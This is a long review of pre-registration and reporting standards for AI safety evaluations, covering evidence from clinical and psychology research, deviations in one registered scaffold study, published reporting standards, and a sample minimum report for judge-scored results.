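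An outside evaluator can keep both the items and the judge out of the developer's reach, so the developer can't tune to the test in private. The evaluator also has less reason to want a pass, unless the developer is paying for the work and may choose someone else next time. Ning and colleagues give this role to an independent authority, which approves the question, holds the sealed test and records the plan before the run. They ran their own demonstrations, so they marked every pass as lacking a formal certificate. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs will contain the test items after the first run. The evaluator then needs either an agreement that the developer won't keep those logs or a fresh set of items for each model.

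## Evidence that pre-registration reduces inflated results

Few AI safety researchers pre-register their evaluations, so the evidence that registration works comes mainly from medicine, psychology and economics. Doctors set up the first trial registries in the 1960s to help recruit patients, and only later used them to find trials with unpublished results.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

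Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute. They recorded whether each found a significant benefit on its primary outcome, the one measure that should decide whether a treatment works. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the American public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) found a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

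The drop is too large to be chance, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused it. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same decades, which left less room for a new drug to help. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for two other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo did not change, and industry co-funding made no difference to the results.

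Their best evidence about the cause is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary one. If those researchers could have chosen their primary outcome after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, about the same share as before 2000. This doesn't prove that the earlier researchers chose their outcomes that way, but doing so would be enough to explain the whole drop. However, Maziarz notes in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that ClinicalTrials.gov at first required very little detail and did not ask for the primary outcome.

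### Registered and unregistered papers

In psychology, the strictest form of registration is the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the researchers collect any data. *An excess of positive results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

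The 96% is hard to believe on its own terms. If a share π of hypotheses are true and a study detects a true effect with probability w (its power), the expected share of positive results is

πw + 0.05 × (1 − π)

Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need an average power of 96% to get positive results 96% of the time, and psychology studies typically have far less. A rate of 44% requires nothing unusual, since with a power of 90% it would mean that about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

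The 52-point gap still reflects several causes. Most of the Registered Reports were replications, and researchers may choose this format for effects they doubt. Half of the Registered Reports that tested something new had positive results, so replications explain only a small part of the gap. Under this format, researchers also can't freely change the analysis and journals can't reject a paper for a dull result, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two constraints.

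The evidence is weaker for ordinary pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a plan but no journal commits to publishing the results. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median correlation of 0.16 in pre-registered studies and 0.36 in others, but did not match the two groups by topic. Van den Akker and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, paired 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 others on related subjects. They did not find fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors in the pre-registered studies, but those studies did have larger samples and more often included a power calculation.

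Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared meta-analyses of the published literature on 15 psychological effects with registered replications of the same effects by many laboratories. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger estimate for 12 of the 15 effects. Comparing estimates of the same effects controls for topic better than the other comparisons do. But the replications also had large samples and a commitment to publish whatever the result, so registration can't account for the whole difference.

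Ordinary registration may have a weak record because the plans are too vague to prevent inflated results, and a study in economics offers some support for this. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do preregistration and preanalysis plans reduce p-hacking and publication bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Registered trials as a group showed as much sign of p-hacking as unregistered ones, but those with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. Researchers who write complete plans may also be more careful in other ways, but the result fits the proposed explanation, because only a detailed plan removes the choices that cause the inflation.

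None of these studies assigned registration at random, so the clearest causal evidence is still the arithmetic and simulations showing that free choice among analyses inflates false positives. The comparisons between papers are consistent with a benefit in practice, perhaps a large one for Registered Reports, but they are a poor guide to how much an AI developer would gain from registering a safety test.

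### How often researchers depart from their plans

Registration does little to restrain researchers who don't follow their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 27 studies that earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two had no deviations from their plans. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. Most deviations concerned the sample size, the rules for excluding participants or the statistical analysis.

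In a larger study, *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023), van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 registrations with the resulting papers. About half of the studies left out at least one registered hypothesis, and more than half added one. Contrary to their expectations, they found no good evidence that the added hypotheses were more often significant, so some of these changes may come from carelessness or from editors asking for shorter papers. Medicine has the same problem despite its longer experience with registration. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered outcomes and judged that 58 needed a correction letter.

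These figures weaken the case that registration keeps researchers to their plans. They also show that registration is useful as a record, because nobody outside the team could have counted the deviations in an unregistered study.

### A retracted claim of high replicability

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, November 2023) looked like strong evidence for registration. It reported that four laboratories had each discovered new effects and then tested one another's discoveries, using large samples, registering their studies and sharing their methods. About 86% of the replications were significant in the expected direction, and the effects were on average nearly as large as in the original tests. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues attributed the high replication rate to these practices.

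The journal retracted it in September 2024. The researchers had said they pre-registered their analyses, but they had not registered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title. The editors were also concerned that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, misstated the hypotheses the project was meant to test, and reported its data and analyses incompletely. The project had begun as a study of whether effects shrink when scientists repeat the studies that found them. The researchers agreed to the retraction because of the false statement about registration but disputed the other concerns.

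Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer could support their criticism of the paper because the project's records were public. The individual experiments may well have replicated as often as the paper reported. But its explanation for the high rate was weak even before the retraction, because every laboratory used the same practices. Without a comparison group using ordinary practices, the team couldn't separate the effect of registration from that of large samples, or of starting with effects that had looked promising in pilots.

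### Nine deviations in one AI safety study

Gringras registered his study of scaffolds on the Open Science Framework, and his paper includes a table of nine differences between the plan and what he did. The table also shows where an earlier version of the paper reported something different, and what it reported.

| Choice | Registered plan | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark instructions | In the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message | As planned (earlier version: in the user's message) |
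| Scorer for refusals | Language-model judge | As planned (earlier version: keyword matching) |
| Critic scaffold | At most one revision | As planned (earlier version: up to two) |
| ReAct scaffold | Calculator, text search and scratchpad | As planned (earlier version: no tools) |
| Specification curve | About 1,000 to 2,000 combinations, 500 permutations | Curves of 18 and 384 combinations |
| Main statistical model | Logistic regression with a separate term for each item | Logistic regression with standard errors clustered by item |
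| Output limit | 1,024 tokens directly, 2,048 in scaffolds | 1,024 everywhere, by mistake |
| Models | Five | Six, with Mistral Large 2 added |
| Length of context | Not specified | Short contexts only in the main analysis |

He marks the first four as resolved. For the scorer, this means he returned to the registered judge and rescored the refusal items. For the other three, it is unclear whether he reran the scaffolds or corrected an inaccurate description. The effects of ReAct on Llama 4, Mistral and Opus are the same to a tenth of a point in both versions, so a corrected description seems more likely. Stating which he did would help anyone trying to repeat the study.

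The changed statistical model is the most technical deviation. The registered model gives every test item its own difficulty, drawn from a distribution with standard deviation σ. The replacement leaves these difficulties out and adjusts only the uncertainty to allow for repeated use of the same items. Leaving them out generally pulls an odds ratio towards 1. If β is the logarithm of the odds ratio in the registered model and b is the one in the replacement, then approximately

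b = β / √(1 + 0.35σ²)

Gringras found an odds ratio of 0.64 for map-reduce, the scaffold that splits a question into parts. If σ were 1.5, the registered model would have given about 0.55, so replacing that model probably made his main result look slightly milder. The 7.3-point drop in safe responses doesn't depend on the choice of model, since he calculated it from the raw proportions. His reason for the change is harder to check. In the earlier version he explained that the registered model had failed to converge, but he now reports that no diagnostics from the fitting are available.

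Adding Mistral did not create the main finding either. Mistral lost 6.1 points under map-reduce, less than the average, so an analysis of the other five models would have shown a slightly larger loss. The output limit is more worrying because it may have favoured his conclusion. Scaffolds tend to make models write more, and he set the limit at half of what he had planned. In one group of Gemini's ReAct answers, 11% of the final calls used at least 1,000 of the 1,024 tokens allowed. The limit may therefore have caused some of the apparent harm from scaffolds by cutting answers short, although the map-reduce loss persists when he drops unreadable answers.

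The smaller specification curve also lacks the planned permutation test. This test shuffles the labels that mark which responses came from a scaffold, recalculates the whole curve hundreds of times, and measures how often chance alone produces a curve as lopsided as the real one. Without it, Gringras can report how many combinations are significant, but that count doesn't test the curve as a whole because the combinations reuse the same responses.

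### What the list leaves out

The largest change, which is not among the nine, was to the sycophancy test. Gringras had registered 500 items from a set of questions about the model itself, such as whether it uses self-attention, a component of most language models. He later realised that they tested knowledge of AI and not a safety property. In an addendum to the registration, he made 500 opinion questions the new sycophancy test and kept the original items as a control with no safety content.

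The control proved useful, because no scaffold significantly lowered scores on it, but it exists because of a mislabelling. In an unregistered paper, he could have presented it as part of the original design, and readers could not have known that it wasn't. He discloses the mislabelling in the introduction and in a table of datasets, but not in the list of deviations.

A second registered experiment, with 14,400 responses, also departed from its plan. It tested whether stronger instructions to look for bias or misconceptions changed a model's answers. The strongest bias instructions lowered scores on the bias benchmark in all six models, by 2.3 (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral). Gringras now calls these results descriptive, because he counted responses that the protocol excluded and did not run the registered tests. He described the items as a fresh sample in the earlier version, but all 600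 are also in the main dataset.

The registration also fixed his predictions about individual benchmarks, and most of them failed:

| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The critic scaffold reduces sycophancy | Confirmed, by 2.1 points |
| Scaffolds make models choose "unknown" more often on the bias benchmark | True of the critic scaffold but not of ReAct, so not confirmed |
| The critic scaffold makes models refuse harmless requests more often | 32.0% against 30.9%, not significant |
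| Scaffolds make no difference on TruthfulQA | Wrong: 64.2% truthful under map-reduce, 83.5% directly |

He had expected map-reduce to have no effect on TruthfulQA, but it did the most damage there. Without the registration, he could easily have written an introduction explaining why splitting up a question should make models less truthful, and readers would have mistaken a surprise for a successful prediction. The surprise was still useful because it helped him discover that the answer options were getting lost, which he then tested in a separate experiment.

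The public record let readers see these changes but didn't prevent them. Gringras still departed from the registered judge, and he alone decided what to put on the list. Reviewers benefit from a registration only if they read it alongside the paper.

### Fragile findings stay fragile

Maziarz argues that even a perfect registration, one that leaves the researcher no choices, would not solve the replication crisis. He reasons that journals reward results that differ from published ones, and that results often depend on small, defensible choices of design and analysis. Teams therefore have a reason to register designs that differ from earlier ones in the hope of a different answer, which he calls "pre-hacking". For example, a drug company might register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit, or one that compares its drug with a sugar pill when a placebo that mimics the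 side effects would give a smaller difference. On his account, contradictory studies accumulate even when each team follows its plan honestly.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the true effect is zero on average but varies between designs with a standard deviation τ, and that every study has a standard error SE. The share of studies that find a significant effect at the 5% level is then

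2 × Φ(−1.96 / √(1 + τ²/SE²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the designs don't differ, τ is 0 and the share is 5%, or one study in 20. If τ equals SE, it is 17%, and if τ is twice SE, it is 38%. About half of the significant results would point each way. Larger samples make this worse, because quadrupling the sample halves SE and leaves τ alone.

AI safety tests fit this description well. Zhang's 12 judge prompts used the same definition of harm but gave widely different violation rates for the same responses. Two teams could register different prompts in good faith and reach opposite verdicts. A developer who knew which wording was lenient could also register that one.

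Maziarz is right about this limit, but registration is still worthwhile. He accepts that an ideal registration makes each study's p-value accurate. A registry also shows how many designs researchers tried, which helps in estimating τ. Running every defensible analysis, one of the remedies he mentions, works better when a registration lists the analyses in advance. For a safety test, researchers could register several judge prompts and state beforehand what verdict follows if their results disagree.

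### Locking in a bad measure

If Gringras had kept to his original plan, he would have published sycophancy scores that actually measured knowledge of AI. Zhu and Zhang committed in advance to requirements that their judges could not realistically meet. In both cases the researchers fixed their measure before they understood it well enough, which is a drawback of committing early.

The usual reply, which Daniël Lakens defended in 2024, is that researchers may deviate from a registration when this makes their conclusions more valid, for example because an assumption turned out to be false. Defenders of registration value it because it lets readers judge how severely a study tested a claim, but Mark Rubin argued in 2025 that it can do this only if researchers may not deviate.

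Rubin's objection is weaker when researchers report the registered analysis beside the changed one, because readers can still see the result of the original test. It is stronger when the registered measure was meaningless, as with the mislabelled items, because the original result then has no bearing on the claim. The replacement measure then needs its own registration, and an addendum provides most of that protection if the researcher files it before running the new items.

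### Exploratory work and simulation studies

Some critics think that pre-registration suits only a narrow kind of research. Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a result's credibility depends more on how well a theory explains the phenomenon than on correct use of significance tests. Rubin and Donkin added in 2024 that researchers who are openly doing exploratory research have less reason to skew their results, because they don't need a significant one.

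Selective reporting can also inflate results in simulation studies, where researchers test a statistical method on artificial data with a known true answer. A researcher with a new method could simulate 20 situations and report only the eight in which it beat its rivals. In *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) argue that preregistration helps mainly by showing which conditions the researchers considered and why. They expect it to help most in late-phase studies of mature methods and generally less in early studies of new ones. They consider Registered Reports especially promising, and they also discuss when to register, how to treat preliminary simulations, and how to guard against registering after the fact.

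Like simulations, AI evaluations let researchers produce new data at will, so the distinction carries over well. A team still working out how to provoke deception in a model would gain little from registering each attempt, and might waste effort on plans it will abandon within days. A test that decides whether a developer releases a model is a late-phase study. By then the team has settled its methods and has an obvious interest in the outcome.

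Registration doesn't forbid exploration. Gringras designed his comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended questions only after his main results had made him suspicious. He fixed the design before collecting the data but did not register it, and he labels the experiment exploratory throughout. It produced some of his most important findings, which readers know to treat as a reason for a further study with new items.

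### The cost in time

Writing a detailed plan takes time, and Registered Reports add a round of peer review before the work can start. A developer who is days away from a release can't wait for that. For ordinary registration, van den Akker and colleagues found that registered psychology studies did not take longer to publish than unregistered ones, but that comparison leaves out the time researchers spent before collecting data.

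Testers need the items, prompts and scoring program before they can run an AI evaluation, so much of the plan has to exist anyway. Pre-registration adds the work of deciding how to handle refusals and unreadable answers, how accurate the judge must be, and which result counts as a pass. Testers who skip those decisions at the start usually have to make them later, after seeing the results. Developers also repeat many of the same tests on each new model, so they can reuse most of a plan and register only the changes. This saves less work when a test is new, or when its results lead the developer to redesign it.

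## Reporting standards for AI evaluations

Most AI evaluations have no registered plan, and even a good plan doesn't show what happened when the test ran. A reporting standard lists what testers should publish with a result so that others can recompute the score and see which scoring rule produced it. This helps whether or not the testers fixed the rule beforehand. For example, a reader who learns that a team counted refusals as failures can decide whether that suits her question, and can avoid comparing the score with one that excludes refusals.

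According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found conflicting MMLU scores for the same LLaMA model. After a long investigation, they traced the conflict to different harnesses, the programs that give a model questions and score its answers. If each score had been reported with the name and version of its harness, they would have had an obvious place to start.

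Summary figures are rarely enough to recompute a result. For example, readers can't tell from accuracy and kappa alone whether a published violation rate is too high or too low, because both metrics stay the same when the judge and the reference labels trade places. Suppose a paper reports only that its judge agreed with human labels on 95.2% of 1,000 responses, with a kappa of 0.60. The judge might have caught 40 of 50 harmful responses and raised 38 false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 80% and a reported violation rate of 7.8% when the true rate is 5.0%. Or it might have caught 40 of 78 harmful responses and raised 10 false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 51% and a reported rate of 5.0% when the true rate is 7.8%.

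### What the main standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes one of the most detailed standards. Its 28 criteria, grouped into six categories, apply to the reports that developers publish with new models, and so far cover only tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and included examples of good answers and a three-page template. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to judge whether a published report contains enough detail to assess.

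In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who run or rely on evaluations, and built a website that assembles a record for each benchmark from existing databases. The website flags missing information but gives no grades.

Governments have mostly written guidance. The International Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which focuses on reporting, to a related series of posts.

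| Standard | Scoring | Checking the judge | Thresholds | Advance commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | How testers graded the answers | Whether they compared an automated grader with people or another grader | Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out | Whether they pre-registered what would overturn their conclusion |
| Reuel and colleagues | The metric, its range and the judge's settings | "Scoring & validation" is a heading in the framework | No heading of its own | A link to a registration |
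| International Network | The same criteria, rubric and grader for every model | Comparison with people on a representative sample; checks for bias and calibration | Outside its scope, as is all interpretation of results | State the purpose and define what is being measured first; log every later change, the reason and the effect |
| ISED | Formula or code, the judge's prompt and version, or the human raters' rubric | How far people audited automated scores | Intended use and confidence intervals, but no threshold | None |

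The American standards agency NIST published its own draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network took three design principles from the draft (comparability, realistic test conditions and cost control), and its July document still cites the initial version. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, the funding page of a project that helps testers prove when they fixed their criteria, reports that the NIST draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration. The project's author has an interest in showing official support, and the comparison doesn't make advance documentation a requirement, but the idea has at least reached a government text. In August NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, on how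 organisations can design their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

A separate project, Evals-Consensus, launched its first guidance in June 2026 after a public consultation and a Delphi exercise, in which experts typically rate proposals over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes recommendations on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, and a public statement signed by people and organisations around the world. The signatures are evidence that many people support shared practices, but they don't show whether the signatories follow them.

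The standards call for much more information about scoring than about commitments made before a run. Reuel and colleagues leave such commitments mainly to registration procedures such as PREP-Eval, because testers' decisions before a run often don't appear in what they publish, and forms that demand this information have discouraged people from using earlier standards. This reasoning is sensible for a database filled automatically from published papers, but weaker for a developer reporting on its own release test, since the developer knows when it fixed the scoring rule and could give the date in one line.

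### How far practice follows

Reuel and colleagues ran their platform over 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries contained none.

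These figures describe a database that may be less complete than its source documents. The platform takes results from leaderboards, volunteers and converters for common evaluation software, so a temperature setting published in the appendix of a developer's report may be missing from it. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record, not in their platform. This fairly describes what a reader can find in one place, but it doesn't show that developers never published the settings.

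The same caution applies to their finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation, or three of the schema's 28 fields. Most descriptive fields come from a collection of benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card, and the figure may reflect the size of the card collection more than the quality of the benchmarks' own documentation.

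Reuel and colleagues report that the field for a link to a pre-registration was filled for 0.0% of the 635 benchmarks. This shows that readers can't find registrations through the platform, but it isn't an estimate of how many testers register. Registered evaluations do exist, including Gringras's. The only other field they name at 0.0% records whether a benchmark is still maintained, and the platform fills it only if developers volunteer the information. Both fields belong to the platform itself and not to the databases it draws on, so one would expect zero if nobody had yet entered anything. The platform also counts fields per benchmark, whereas testers register a particular study, and hundreds of teams may use the same benchmark.

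Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several parties had reported results, scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold in 7.2% of pairs. In a narrower set of 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same metric, the share was 51.9%. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences are probably noise.

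Audits of papers avoid the problem of an incomplete database. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 about systems that chain several steps, such as searching documents and then answering. Of these papers, 75% lacked controls on randomness and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps. Gringras discovered that his map-reduce scaffold was losing the answer options only because he had such records and could trace what each call had received.

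Human labels also get little documentation. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long generated texts. More than half didn't report whether the human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they had resolved disagreements. Where reviewers labelled the same responses, the researchers already had the data to calculate agreement, so reporting it would have taken little extra work.

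*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles specifically for safety papers, including independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty, and scores each principle 0, 1 or 2. In a trial on eight published papers, the ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.79. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the figure may be too high if it pools the principles, because the uncertainty principle scored near zero in every area of research.

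Navaie also registered a larger survey of at least 30 papers and published a pilot with ten, using simpler yes-or-no markers:

| Marker | Papers that met it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
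| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

Navaie concludes from the last row that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. But a paper met that marker only if it cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its own central claim, and other teams can usually replicate a result only after its publication. A better measure would follow each paper for a few years and count later replications. The pilot also had a single coder, who was proposing the code that the results support. Navaie acknowledges the single coder and the small sample, and the full survey will have two coders.

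Thorough reporting is possible at low cost. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of five language-model judges, fixed its hypotheses, metrics, tests and selection rules before sending any request to a judge. It collected all 129,770 planned judgements for $236.69 and reported that 27 (0.021%) were still unreadable after one retry. It also reported the worst rate for any judge under any condition, 0.105%, so a reader can see that no rule for unreadable answers could have changed the results much. An appendix lists every change to the plan, with its date and the state of the experiment at the time. The paper calls this a self-registration, since the plan was not deposited with an outside registry. It prints only the first eight digits of the plan's hash, which is too few to rule out a substituted plan.

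### A minimum report for a judge-scored result

A tester who has checked a judge against human labels already has nearly all the information a reader needs. The next table shows a minimum report for a test in which Judge B labelled 10,000 responses. The dates, unreadable judgements and trial prompts are invented for the example. The intervals for prevalence, sensitivity and specificity use Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula for small counts and gives slightly different results.

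| Entry | Judge B |
|---|---|
| Result | 780 of 10,000 responses flagged (7.8%); corrected rate 5.0% (3.1% to 6.9%) |
| Threshold | Pass if the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 8%; the bound is 6.6%, so the model passes |
| Reference labels | 1,000 responses drawn at random from the same test; two people labelled each one without seeing the judge's label and settled differences by discussion |
| Two-by-two counts | Harmful: 40 flagged, 10 passed. Harmless: 38 flagged, 912 passed |
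| Prevalence in the reference set | 5.0% (3.8% to 6.5%) |
| Sensitivity | 80% (67% to 89%) |
| Specificity | 96.0% (94.6% to 97.1%) |
| Chance-corrected agreement | Cohen's kappa 0.60 (0.50 to 0.70) |
| Abstentions and unreadable answers | 12 of the 10,000 judgements, still unreadable after one retry, counted as flags; none in the reference set |
| Date of the scoring rule | Judge version, prompt, program and threshold fixed on 2 March, with the hash published that day; first response scored on 9 March |
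| Every rule tried | Three judge prompts, on 300 other labelled responses, half of them harmful; 249, 264 and 258 correct labels; the second prompt used; no changes after 2 March |

A reader can use these entries to redo the calculation under her own assumptions. If she thinks the 12 unreadable judgements concerned harmless responses, she can subtract them from the flags, which gives a corrected rate of 4.8%. She can also see that the uncertainty in specificity matters more than the uncertainty in sensitivity. Moving the sensitivity between the ends of its interval changes the corrected rate from 6.0% to 4.5%, while moving the specificity changes it from 3.2% to 6.4%.

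Counts are better than percentages because rounding loses information. For example, a reader given only the judge's accuracy (95%), sensitivity (80%) and specificity (96%) would calculate a prevalence of 6.3% in the reference set, when the actual prevalence is 5.0%.

According to the entry on reference labels, people worked without seeing the judge's output, because suggestions influence labellers. In an experiment described in Hindustan Times, crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and shifted their choices towards the model's. The same model then scored higher when the researchers tested it against the labels made with its suggestions. If people had made the reference labels by checking Judge B's labels, its sensitivity and specificity would probably both look too high.

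Readers have to trust that the list of rules tried is complete, but requiring the list is still useful, because a tester who tried ten prompts and lists three has made a false statement, while one who isn't asked has only left something out. The requirement also reminds honest testers to keep a log. In the example, the three prompts were compared on responses separate from those used for the table, so choosing the best prompt didn't inflate the reported sensitivity and specificity.

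### Secret test items

The minimum report reveals no test items, so testers can publish it even when the requests are dangerous. The scoring rule is harder to share. A judge that marks answers about making a toxin may need a rubric listing the correct steps, and publishing that rubric would give readers the instructions. The tester can instead publish the rubric's hash and show the text to a trusted reviewer.

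ISED similarly advises openness by default, except for dangerous datasets, jailbreak methods and test sets that could end up in training data. For a dataset about weapons, evaluators would publish how they built and validated it, a general description and perhaps some artificial examples. They would send details of successful jailbreaks to the developer or a government institute, and tell the public only what doesn't help an attacker. Navaie's code includes a four-level disclosure scale for the same purpose.

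*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that developers already share many details with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. But a wider range of experts could find flaws in the methods if these details were public. Some work on standards is also private. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs a working group on biological evaluations meant to contribute to voluntary guidance and reporting conventions. Membership is by invitation, the list of members is private, and participants may not attribute remarks to one another. These rules probably make discussion franker, but outsiders will have to judge the conventions without knowing who shaped them.

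Keeping items secret also protects a test from contamination. NIST's new evaluation programme, which began in July 2026 with models that process images and text, uses datasets that developers never see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. As a compromise, ISED suggests publishing part of a benchmark and withholding the rest. A model that scores much better on the public part has probably seen it in training. The comparison needs a random split and many questions. With 500 questions in each part and a true score of 80% on both, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 5 points. ISED also warns that developers can generate new training questions from the published ones, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share. How large is still an open question.

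When test items are secret, readers can't examine and dispute them, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with the ten requests about political activities. A tester who withholds the items should name an independent reviewer who has read a random sample of them, and report how many the reviewer judged valid.

### Complete reports of invalid tests

A report can be complete even if the test it describes is bad. Gringras could have correctly filled in every line of the minimum report for his mislabelled sycophancy items. Reuel and colleagues note the same limit in their completeness score, which measures whether the fields have content, not whether the evaluation was rigorous. ISED asks evaluators to explain why their metric measures what they claim, which at least gives readers an argument to examine. It also warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming.

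High agreement between reviewers is especially easy to mistake for validity. The Hindustan Times article describes a public-service chatbot that explains correctly who qualifies for a benefit but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer marks the answer correct because the rules are accurate, and another marks it wrong because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. A rubric that mentions only accuracy would remove the disagreement and raise the kappa, but citizens who relied on the answer would still miss the deadline.

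Language-model judges can come to agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* found this after clarifying the wording of rubrics without using any human labels. A tester who reported only the agreement between judges would have shown an improvement that a comparison with human labels didn't confirm.
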